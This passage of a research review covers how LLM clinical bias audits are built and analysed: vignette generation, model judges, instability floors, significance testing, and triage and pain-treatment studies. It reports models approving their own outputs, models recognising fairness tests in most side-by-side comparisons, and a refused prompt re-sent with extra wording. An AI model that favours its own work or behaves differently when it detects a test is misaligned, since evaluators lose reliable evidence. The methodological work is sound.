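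A model that checks its own writing may repeat its mistakes. In the system built by Oren and colleagues, the same model writes the case and then checks whether the text follows the diagram. Alibaba's Qwen models approved their own cases at the first attempt and found no violations. Because of this risk, which the team calls "fluent self-approval", they added an outside model and human raters.

*Tell Me You're Biased Without Telling Me You're Biased!* (Adiba and Beheshti, 2025) used only models to judge whether its altered questions were factual, clinically relevant and coherent. GPT-4o, which had also written the questions, scored them higher than GPT-4.1 did on all nine measures (three criteria for each of three datasets). GPT-4o may have favoured its own questions, but GPT-4.1 may simply be stricter. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model that had not written the questions, rated their factual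 consistency even higher than GPT-4o did. Without clinicians' ratings for comparison, we can't tell which model's scores were most accurate.

Several models that agree with each other are not much better. Oren and colleagues had two doctors and three models rate how well grounded each story was. For the cases based only on demographic details, the doctors' agreement with each other was 0.94 and the models' was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Across all five raters it fell to 0.66, so the doctors and the models were applying different standards. On the narrower task of deciding whether a text described one part of the disorder as leading to another, the models agreed with the doctors (0.67) about as well as the doctors agreed with each other (0.63). A model may therefore be fairly good at judging a text's content but still poor at judging whether the text is a good case.

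An edit can also score high for plausibility and still fail its purpose. In a second experiment, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues asked models to make a small clinical change that would make a different exam answer correct. In a case about a 24-year-old man with signs of Crohn's disease, GPT-4o mini changed the man to a woman. The automated judge scored this 5 out of 5 because the patient could realistically be either sex, but the right answer stayed the same. A bias study would have the opposite problem if a realistic edit changed the right answer when it should not have.

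Of the 900 attempts, 672 failed, and the study classified none of the failures as implausible. Either the models almost never write implausible changes or the judge almost never flags them. Because no clinician was involved, we can't tell which from the results. GPT-4o mini was also both one of the models tested and the main judge. It scored 837 of the 900 attempts, so it scored at least 87 of its own 150.

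Model judges are probably weakest at assessing cultural fit. *DIWALI* (2025), a study of adapting texts for Indian readers, found that two model judges scored cultural relevance about 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than human raters. It suggests that the models give too much credit for surface changes such as a new proper noun. Such a judge might approve a vignette because the patient has been renamed Priya, even if other details are wrong.

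### Stereotypes in generated cases

When a language model writes the base case, it also determines the patient's demographics. In 2023, Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent patients with various diseases and compared the patients' race and gender with American health statistics. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two newer reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote 100 cases for each combination of 10 prompts and 18 conditions, for a total of 36,000 cases across both models.

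For each condition, the researchers subtracted a group's real share of patients from its share of the generated cases. If 60 percent of the generated patients with HIV are Black and the true figure is 40 percent, the difference is +20 points. The table gives the median across the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets:

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
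| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Female | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini, 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-4, which had a median excess of 15 points for Black patients. The newer models therefore look worse, but Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier paper and did not rerun the model. The excess of Black patients was especially clear in conditions that people associate with them, such as sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure.

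This may happen because the models make each case as typical as possible. If 60 percent of people with a disease are women, choosing the most typical patient every time produces only women. Both models did exaggerate the share of whichever gender was more common in the real statistics. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning also mentioned that a disease was more prevalent in some group, but never used actual figures. Whatever the cause, someone who reads many such cases gets a distorted picture of who falls ill.

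A counterfactual study removes the imbalance because every case appears with every label. But the generator may have fitted other details to the original label. If it wrote a lupus case about a Black woman, it may have included a job, a family history or a second illness to match. Those details remain when "Black" is changed to "White", so the "White" variant may fit them less well than the "Black" one.

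One remedy is to choose the patient's background separately from the disease. The psychiatric intake study did this for cultural identity, and Oren and colleagues drew age, gender and ethnicity independently for each patient. Random draws sometimes produce odd combinations, so they had a model reject implausible ones, such as a widowed 19-year-old. This filtering can bring the stereotypes back, because a checker that rejects every unusual patient leaves only typical ones. Reviewers should reject combinations that are impossible or that change the medical question, and keep those that are merely uncommon.

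### Templates, free rewriting and edit checks

With a fixed template, such as the one Aljohani and colleagues used, only the cue changes, but the result is text that no doctor would write. Templates also tend to be short, and *EQUITRIAGE* lists what its structured cases leave out, including how ill the patient looks, how hard they are breathing and whether they can walk. A triage nurse uses all of this, and a model without it may rely more on the details it does have.

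Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, measured how much this matters. They took 1,001 real notes on intensive care patients and made a bare template of each one, containing only the patient's age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs. They then changed one item at a time and asked eight models to predict whether the patient would die and how long the stay would be. When they changed a vital sign, the average flip rate was:

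| Prediction | Real notes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 4.4% | 21.9% |
| Length of stay | 3.4% | 29.0% |

The same change had five to eight times as much effect in a template as in a full note, probably because a full note contains so much other information. For vital signs, this greater sensitivity is partly an improvement, since predictions of death moved in the medically expected direction 88 percent of the time with templates and 67 percent with full notes. But if the effect of a demographic cue grew as much, a model would look far more biased than it is on real notes. These figures cover only vital signs, though, and one model's predictions of death were less sensitive in the templates.

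Free rewriting avoids the bare style but can change more than the cue. In the questions that a model rewrote for Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri, several patients' symptoms begin at a family gathering. If that setting appears more often for one culture than another, the comparison between cultures partly measures the effect of the setting.

Checking the edits can limit this drift. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues ran every altered note through diff, a standard program that lists the differences between two files, and sent anything unexpected to a person. They also checked the notes by hand and found errors in about 5 percent of the vital signs that a model had extracted from them, which they corrected before the test. The demographic details, which came from structured hospital records, had no errors.

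A program like diff shows which words changed, but not whether the case still makes sense. In *DeVisE*, the "very low" band for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, runs from 1 to 70. The diastolic reading stays as it was, and its normal band is 60 to 79. Most of these edits therefore put the systolic pressure below the diastolic. Only the intended value has changed, but a doctor would reject the case because such a reading is physically impossible.

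For rewritten text, a list of changed words is too long to be useful, but a program can extract every number, symptom, drug and past illness from the base case and the variant, and flag anything that appears in only one of them. A clinician then has to read only the flagged passages and the cue.

Researchers can also combine the two methods. A model drafts a few dozen natural sentences that convey the cue, clinicians and members of the group review them, and the researchers insert the approved sentences unchanged, keeping the rest of the case identical. An approved sentence may still not fit every case, so researchers can use simple rules to remove obvious mismatches, such as a patient over 65 described as a student, and reviewers can check a sample of the remaining pairs.

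## Repeated-run studies that separate bias from random variation

Even when a demographic cue is plausible and the model reads it correctly, the answer may change only because models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Few bias studies have measured how often this happens. In the most thorough study that did, changing the patient's race or sex changed the answer about as often as rerunning the same prompt.

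### Why an identical prompt can get a different answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer.

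In practice it sometimes doesn't, because computers round numbers, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00 and then adds 0.004 again, the result rounds to 1.00 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

Companies that host models process many users' prompts together in batches. *LLM-42*, a 2026 paper on making models deterministic, explains that the order in which chips add numbers depends partly on batch size. Batch size changes with load, so the advice a patient gets can depend on how busy the service is. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes an analysis that names these changes in load and batch size as the main reason hosted models' answers vary.

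Rounding changes a model's top token only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, but gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent in another. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026), processing 32 prompts together instead of one at a time changed a small model's top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, all of them near ties. Running the prompts alone a second time changed none.

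One different token can change all the text after it, so long answers are more likely to vary between runs. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. For two models that don't write out long reasoning, the standard deviation was below 2 points.

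This can bias a vignette study if the researcher sends all the vignettes about insured patients in the morning and those about uninsured patients at night. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend interleaving the variants in random order and recording the time of each request, which also helps guard against bias from a model update during the study.

### How often a clinical agent disagrees with itself

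Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the instability floor of an AI agent, meaning how often its decisions differ between runs on the same patient description. The agent triages the patient, orders tests, receives fixed results, reassesses, prescribes and writes up the case. They ran each of 16 vignettes ten times and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so there were 45 × 16 × 6 = 4,320 comparisons. The decisions of the main model, which the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, differed in 374 of them, or 8.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.6 to 11.7).

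| Decision | Instability floor |
|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Give any opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% |
| Rate as highly urgent | 7.6% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% |
| Advise caution with controlled drugs | 17.9% |

The last figure may partly reflect a vague question, since the agent had no criteria for when to advise caution. With only 16 cases, the order of the middle rows is also uncertain.

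Most of the instability came from a few difficult decisions. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 vignette-decision pairs. A study can therefore get a low floor by choosing easy cases, and estimating the floor from a handful of cases is unreliable. An earlier run with four vignettes gave an estimate of 13.6 percent.

Across six models, the noise floor ranged from 2.5 percent for Qwen3 4B to 23.7 percent for Phi-3 Mini, a model of almost the same size. Model size, developer and hosting did not predict the noise floor, so researchers have to measure it for each model they test.

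Setting the temperature to 0 removed the floor in three of the four locally run models and reduced it to 2.7 percent in the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. A hosted model, gpt-oss-20b, still had a floor of 2.3 percent. But if hospitals use a model at a higher temperature, a test at temperature 0 can give the wrong size for a label's effect. Suppose a label raises the probability of a referral from 49 to 51 percent. At temperature 0 the answer would change every time, although the referral rate for patients would rise by only 2 percentage points. The same test would miss a rise from 60 to 90 percent, because referral is the more likely answer with or without the label.

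Comparing averages between runs does not measure how often individual answers change at random. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that Omar and colleagues' published study reran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between runs, but individual answers can change often while the averages stay the same.

### Three controls and a cautionary pilot

Before the main measurements, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a pilot with four vignettes, six decisions and one run per version. Besides demographic changes, the pilot included an identical rerun, a sham attribute (eye colour) and a rare word (an invented nationality). The rare word tests whether the model is reacting to an unfamiliar term rather than to the patient characteristic it describes.

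| Change from the reference patient | Decisions that changed, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | 5 |
| Sham attribute | 2 |
| Rare word | 1 |
| Black woman on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) | 6 |
| White man with private insurance and limited English | 4 |
| Black man with private insurance | 3 |
| White woman with private insurance | 1 |
| White man on Medicaid | 0 |

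Without the identical rerun, six changes out of 24 for the Black woman on Medicaid would have looked like a finding. But four vignettes are far too few for the pilot to show that there was no bias. The model also declined one of the reference prompts, and the team sent it again with extra wording, so the "identical" rerun did not match the reference on the two prescribing decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about bias from the pilot. They count a demographic effect as credible only if it exceeds the largest of the three control effects, which is still a sensible rule.

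### Why a flip rate inside the floor does not prove fairness

Bellibatlu and colleagues use a short calculation to show why a model can still be unfair when its flip rate is no higher than its floor.

Let p be the probability that the model sends the patient to the emergency department in one variant, and q the probability in the other. If the runs are independent, the two answers differ when the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

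> flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Running the first variant twice puts p in place of q, which gives its floor, 2p(1 − p). The second variant's floor is 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two floors from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (q − p)². Therefore

> expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (q − p)²

Suppose that p is 0.5 and q is 0.6. The floors are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49. Adding the squared difference between p and q, 0.01, gives an expected flip rate of 0.50, the same as the first variant's floor. A researcher who measured only that floor would see no effect, although the model sends 10 more patients in every 100 to the emergency department in the second variant.

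The flip rate can fall below the first variant's floor. If the label lowers the probability of a referral from 0.4 to 0.2, that floor is 0.48 and the flip rate is 0.44. Judged by its flip rate, the model would look unusually stable even though the label halved the patient's chance of a referral.

The signed difference avoids this weakness because it doesn't square the shift. A 10-point shift changes the signed difference by 10 points but adds only 1 point to the flip rate.

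Researchers can test a signed difference in yes-or-no answers with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the answer changed. If the label has no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way. In the chest-pain example with 100 cases, 10 of the 12 changes went against the uninsured patient. If the label had no effect, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 4 percent. The test needs only one run of each variant per case.

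The test misses effects that cancel out across cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a label that raised the probability of a decision by 10 points in every case where there was room. The test detected the effect 94 percent of the time with 300 cases and 44 percent of the time with 100. When the label raised the probability in half of the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected an effect only 5 percent of the time even with 300 cases, no more often than its allowed rate of false alarms. To find effects that differ between cases, a researcher must run both variants of each case many times.

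### How many cases a study needs

The floor also helps to predict how small an effect a study can detect. With one run of each variant, the variance that randomness adds to a case's signed difference equals the average of the two floors. Over n cases, the standard error is therefore √(floor ÷ n), if the true effect is similar in every case. The minimum detectable difference is usually the effect that a study has an 80 percent chance of finding at the 5 percent significance level. This is 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80 percent chance):

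> minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √(floor ÷ n)

With a floor of 8.7 percent and 100 cases, the smallest detectable difference is 8.3 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 1,700 cases. Extra runs of the same cases also reduce random variation, but they can't show whether a result holds for other cases. A researcher who wants to know the average effect should therefore usually add cases first.

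### The pain audit of November 2026

Young and Matthews applied most of these ideas in their test of racial and sex bias in pain treatment. They first tested four open models on the six cases that no clinician had reviewed, then tested 24 configurations of 17 models on the same cases. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting or numerical precision. They also tested 17 of these configurations on the 50 Q-Pain cases. Across both studies, they analysed 58,080 answers.

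Each case appeared with eight patients: a man and a woman who were Black, White, Hispanic or Asian. One version of the six cases stated race and sex, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", and the other gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington, and an age. The named versions of the Q-Pain cases kept their pronouns, which still revealed the patient's sex. The models rated pain from 0 to 10. They also chose a class of painkiller for the six cases, and for Q-Pain they decided whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high.

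In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain score, and the four models repeated it in 61 to 100 percent of their answers. This would have hidden any bias in the ratings, so Young and Matthews replaced the scores with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

The study compared each of the other seven patients with the White man for every configuration, set of cases, kind of cue and outcome, which gave 1,386 comparisons.

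**Pairing.** Every comparison used the same case for both patients, which removed the variation due to the case. That was 79 to 99 percent of the variation in Q-Pain pain ratings. Young and Matthews also gave both patients the same random seed where the model accepted one, which greatly reduced random variation in some models. With race and sex stated, Ministral 3 14B changed its rating in 35 percent of reruns of the six cases with a new seed, but gave two patients with the same seed different ratings in only 5 percent of comparisons. Sharing a seed made no difference in half of the configurations that accepted one, including all of those with reasoning switched on.

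Same-seed flip rates should not be compared with an ordinary floor, because the formula for the flip rate assumes independent runs. So Ministral's 5 percent flip rate doesn't mean that changing the patient made the model more stable. When Young and Matthews used different seeds for the two patients on Q-Pain, the flip rate exceeded the floor by a median of 0.5 percentage points and a maximum of 4.2.

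For each patient and kind of cue, Q-Pain gave 150 pairs of answers, from three runs of each of 50 cases. These pairs are not independent, because anything odd about a case affects all three of its runs. Young and Matthews therefore averaged the runs and analysed one difference per case.

If the patient's identity has no effect, each case's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Six cases have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs. In the two most extreme patterns, all six differences have the same sign, so the P value can't be lower than 2 ÷ 64 = 0.031. Running each case a thousand times would not lower this limit.

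A P value of 0.031 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Young and Matthews applied the Holm method to each set of seven comparisons, which requires the smallest P value to be below 0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.007. A test on six cases can never produce a P value that low, and at least nine cases would be needed. The study therefore depends almost entirely on the Q-Pain cases.

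Across the whole study, 25 of the 1,386 comparisons had a P value below 0.05. If identity had no effect and the tests were exact, about 69 would. Tests with few cases or few changed answers rarely get below the threshold, so the low count is not evidence of fairness. No comparison remained significant after Young and Matthews controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results that a study declares significant.

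Six comparisons survived the less strict correction within sets of seven. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than the White man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often. Chance could explain the number of results, since about five of Q-Pain's 102 sets could contain a false alarm and the six results came from five sets. Their shared direction is more interesting, although four of the six came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With stated labels, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than White patients' on average. The median gap was 0.03 points on the ten-point scale, which is too small to matter to a patient.

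### What the pain audit could have missed

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the study was too small. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin, then determines whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside it.

For pain ratings, Young and Matthews chose a margin of 1 point, half the change that patients with chronic pain typically find important. All 574 differences in ratings passed. That margin is wide for a study of bias, but 237 of the 238 differences on Q-Pain also passed at 0.25 points. This is strong evidence that the models rated pain almost equally in these cases.

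The evidence on opioids is weaker:

| Margin on Q-Pain | Offer of an opioid: differences that passed | High dose: differences that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 229 of 238 | 222 of 238 |
| 5 points | 170 of 238 | 118 of 238 |

The smallest margin that covered every difference was about 16 points for both outcomes. The intervals for strong opioids reached −25 and +20 points on the six cases in the first study, so these cases provide very little evidence about prescribing.

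Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with abdominal pain in which 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men received an opioid, a gap of 11 percentage points. On Q-Pain, the minimum detectable difference in opioid offers was at most 8.7 points, or about 11 after correction for seven comparisons. A gap as large as the one between those patients would therefore probably have been detected in most configurations, if the model had room to treat patients differently.

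Nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so they had little room to offer one more often to anyone else. Llama 3.3 70B offered one to every patient. Its calculated minimum detectable difference is zero because its answers never varied, so the figure isn't evidence of perfect precision. An opioid was also the right choice in all 50 cases, so the study can't show whether models wrongly give opioids to some groups more than others.

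Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the gap came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for White men. Compared with the other name, Todd Walsh, the average difference was only 0.01 points. If the study had used only Greg Baker as the reference instead of two names per group, it might have reported a probably spurious bias against White men.

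When the vignette stated race and sex, the share of answers giving the White man the high dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent across models. It also varied with the setup. Gemma 3 12B gave him the high dose in 6 percent of answers on the researchers' own computer and in 31 percent on a commercial service that used higher numerical precision, different software and a different prompt format. A hospital therefore can't assume that results from one version of a model apply to another.

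Young and Matthews used one prompt wording and required short, structured answers, so their results may not hold for longer conversations. They also wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

### A name audit with its main test fixed in advance

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question changes which group a model favours. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test before collecting any data, so they could not pick the analysis that gave the most striking result.

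Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the requests concerned hiring, lending or medical triage. These used 12 base profiles for each domain and 40 names that signalled race and gender. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four profiles.

The reversal did not appear, and switching from rating to ranking changed the gap between Black and White job applicants by 0.01 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. In triage, the average ratings of Black and White patients differed by 0.003 points, and the confidence interval excluded a gap larger than about 0.02. Young and Matthews incorrectly describe this study as finding that the choice between rating and ranking mattered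 as much as the names did.

The order of the list did seem to matter. Being first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. The interval for the gap between these two figures includes zero, so list order may not matter more than the names. Vignettes that show one patient at a time avoid order effects, which remain a problem for a system that ranks everyone in a waiting room.

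Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to check that their method could find bias. The method estimated a gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval included zero. The triage study could therefore miss a small bias. It could reliably detect only a shift of 0.23 places or more, while the largest penalty in the charity study was 0.067 places.

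The triage results also deserve less weight because Morla and colleagues, whose profiles the study used, found that their experts agreed with the intended answer in 67 percent of triage cases, compared with 88 percent in hiring and 92 percent in lending. A clinician also objected to the yes-or-no question, because triage decides who goes first and does not turn patients away. Vohra and Ravikiran ran their models at temperature 0 and acknowledge that some answers may still have varied between runs, but they did not measure that variation.

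Their study also provides evidence on whether models recognise a bias test. When four profiles were identical except for names from different groups, the models ranked them equally every time. In response to an open question about the purpose of the request, the models described 89 percent of these comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. They did so just as often when the four profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the identical text may have revealed the test. They described 0 percent of single profiles with a name this way. Showing one named patient at a time therefore seems much less likely to reveal the purpose of a study.

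Different tests can also identify different models as the most biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten ways of measuring bias on ten models. The methods ranked the models similarly only for age bias, and that agreement was not significant under the stricter rule the study used elsewhere.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false result because of a mistake in how they assigned names to applications in the hiring task. The mistake gave applicants with Black names weaker applications. When the instructions were reworded, these applicants received an average rating of 3.01, compared with 3.43 for applicants with White names, so the new wording seemed to have created a large bias. But the averages had already been 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the new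 wording on the racial gap was −0.01, with an interval that included zero. Rerunning the prompts would not have revealed the mistake, because each run would have repeated the same unequal comparison.

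## Tests on real patient records and comparisons with clinicians

Unlike invented cases, hospital records describe real patients and often show what happened to them next, so a researcher can sometimes check whether a change in the model's answer would have hurt someone. But a note about a woman may still seem to describe a woman after the researcher changes the label to "man".

Much of the research also relies on records from a single hospital. MIMIC-IV-ED is a research database of about 425,000 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. The five main triage studies all use records from this hospital, and three of them test for bias only on those records. If its nurses grade patients in an unusual way, that could affect the results of all five.

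### Turning a record into a pair

The simpler method puts a record's structured fields, such as the complaint, vital signs and medications, into a template. *EQUITRIAGE*, by the two researchers who later ran the pain audit, uses this method. Its database contains no names, so the researchers invented first names to match each patient's race and gender. When they swap a patient's gender, they also replace the first name with another from the same racial group.

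The other method is to edit the notes themselves. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite notes from Bordeaux University Hospital so that male patients became female and vice versa. This is harder in French than in English because adjectives and participles also have to change. Two reviewers, one of them an emergency physician, checked 500 of the rewrites and classed none as a failure.

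Even in a perfectly rewritten record, a medication or a past illness can suggest the patient's original sex. Earlier clinicians may also have asked women different questions, which affects what the note contains. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, found that such details can trigger bias even after the explicit identifiers are removed.

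Traces also make the swapped version slightly odder than the original, so a model may react to the oddness and not to the sex. Swapping in both directions helps to separate the two. Let d be the effect of describing the patient as a woman, and c the effect of the edit itself. If c is the same in both directions, then

> man changed to woman: d + c
>
> woman changed to man: −d + c

Half the difference between the two results gives d, and half their sum gives c. The Bordeaux results show why this matters. Each figure is the percentage of records that became less urgent minus the percentage that became more urgent:

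| What changed | Man to woman | Woman to man | Effect of "woman" (d) | Effect of the edit (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 1.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Text of the note only | −10.3 | −12.3 | 1.0 | −11.3 |
| Sex field only | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

Editing only the text made patients seem more urgent whichever way their sex was changed, so the shift can't reflect a preference for men or women. The most likely cause is that the edits disrupted the record. A study that edited only the text, and only changed women to men, might have reported a 12-point bias.

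### A model that imitates nurses

Guerra-Adames and colleagues wanted to audit nurses rather than language models. They used more than 140,000 Bordeaux admissions and trained a model to reproduce the urgency levels that nurses had recorded. Its agreement with the nurses was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between human experts in published studies ranges from 0.61 to 0.81. If such a model treats the two versions of a patient differently, it may have learned the difference from the nurses.

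Across both directions, the female version was more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level, by 1.1 percentage points in Bordeaux and 2.2 points in the Boston records. (*EQUITRIAGE* cites this study under another title and gives figures of over 150,000 admissions and a gap of about 2.1 percent.) The average difference in Bordeaux was 0.011 levels on a five-level scale, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider unlikely to matter to any individual patient.

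The model also received the nurse's sex. The gap appeared in records that female nurses had graded and was close to zero in those that male nurses had graded. This supports the idea that the model learned a real pattern, because a random quirk would not be expected to vary with the nurse's sex. But the evidence about the nurses is indirect. Nobody observed them, and they saw and heard things that the notes leave out.

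The researchers also retrained the model on Boston notes without any mention of sex. The gap in average urgency between real men and women fell from 0.033 levels to 0.0005, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly. Any remaining traces of a patient's sex in the notes therefore had no measurable effect on the average, at least in this hospital.

### Five models and 9,346 gender swaps

*EQUITRIAGE* (May 2026) asked five models to assign levels on the ESI triage scale, using four prompts, and collected 374,275 answers at temperature 0. One prompt, called "blind", removed the patient's name, age and gender and replaced pronouns with "they".

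| Model | Flip rate, standard prompt | Flip rate, blind prompt | Flips against women ÷ flips against men | Signed difference against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

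A flip "against women" gives the female version the less urgent level. The last column follows from the flip rate and the ratio.

The paper concludes that all five models respond to gender more than chance can explain, because every flip rate exceeds a preset 5 percent threshold. The blind results contradict this. Removing the name, age, gender and pronouns should make both versions of a case identical, so any remaining flips measure the model's instability. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron flipped about as often or more often with the blind prompt. Instability may differ between prompts, but a 5 percent threshold is too low for these three models. The researchers measured instability directly only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 reruns changed.

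The direction of the flips is better evidence, because random flips should go both ways equally often. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level more than twice as often as the man (95 percent confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44), and the ratio fell to 1.00 with the blind prompt. Nemotron flipped almost four times as often as Gemini, but its signed difference was about the same size and went against men.

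*EQUITRIAGE* describes its effects as much larger than the Bordeaux result, but it compares ratios with percentages. In percentage points, only DeepSeek's gap is clearly larger than the 2.2 points that Guerra-Adames and colleagues found in the Boston records.

Chest pain produced the most lopsided results. DeepSeek flipped against women in 91 of these cases and against men in 10, and Gemini's ratio was nearly 5 to 1. Heart disease is more common in men than in women of the same age, though women's risk approaches men's as they get older. Real differences in heart risk would therefore be more likely to make the ratio fall with age, but Gemini's ratio across all complaints rose from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over.

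The researchers then changed the gender and the name separately. With DeepSeek, changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.57, while changing only the name gave 1.02, so the model was reacting mainly to the stated gender. The Gemini results are much harder to interpret. Changing either detail alone flipped 18 to 19 percent of answers, more than changing both. The paper suggests that the model's answers are more stable when the name matches the stated gender. However, the researchers ran the single-change prompts through a different hosting service from the one used for the original answers, and this alone could have caused many of the flips.

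Removing the name and gender but keeping the age left DeepSeek with a ratio of 1.25, and the paper infers that age accounts for some of the bias. This doesn't follow, because the edited case was compared with the original, which still included the name and gender. Removing them from both versions would again have made the two identical.

A common fairness check, which compares later hospital admission rates among patients given the same urgency level, would have missed DeepSeek's bias. At each level DeepSeek assigned, the rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

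Telling the models to ignore demographics did not reliably help. DeepSeek's signed difference fell only from 4.4 to 4.1 points. GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate rose from 9.9 to 38.1 percent, and its small gap against women became a gap of about 4 points against men.

### Race and sex together

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) started with 205 patients from the public part of the Boston database and dropped those with mostly missing data. They made 12 versions of each of the remaining 190 patients, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models, including GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models, assigned urgency levels to the resulting 2,280 cases.

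GPT-4o mini had the largest gap. Its average level was 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for White men, with lower numbers meaning more urgent. That model and both Claude 3 models rated women as more urgent than men overall, the opposite of DeepSeek's pattern in *EQUITRIAGE*.

The paper overstates how consistent the results are. It says that White men were the least prioritised group in all seven models, but its own averages show this in only three, including one tie. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, Black men were the least prioritised. The paper also says that every model showed significant bias, but neither Gemini nor o3-mini showed a significant difference by sex, race or their combination.

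The size of the gaps is also uncertain, because the averages may not cover all 190 patients. GPT-4o mini's averages are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests that they cover only 65 patients. The averages for the other three models with large gaps similarly suggest between 42 and 60 patients. If the missing patients are the ones whose level never changed, GPT-4o mini's gap of 0.66 levels would shrink to about 0.23 across all 190.

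Lee and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step reduced bias, while *EQUITRIAGE* found that it raised the flip rate in four of five models. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement, since longer answers flip more often by chance. But DeepSeek's signed difference also rose, from 4.4 to about 8.6 points, and in Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's differences by combined sex and race became significant only when it reasoned step by step. Neither study supports a general rule about how step-by-step reasoning affects bias.

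### Teams of models

Some developers combine several copies of a model into a team that discusses a case before deciding, hoping the discussion will correct individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this also removes bias. They built cases from 120 real patient encounters in Boston and changed only the patient's race. Each team had five copies of one open model. The copies answered alone, discussed the case for two rounds and then merged their answers. The study tested five models with four patterns of communication each, for 20 kinds of team.

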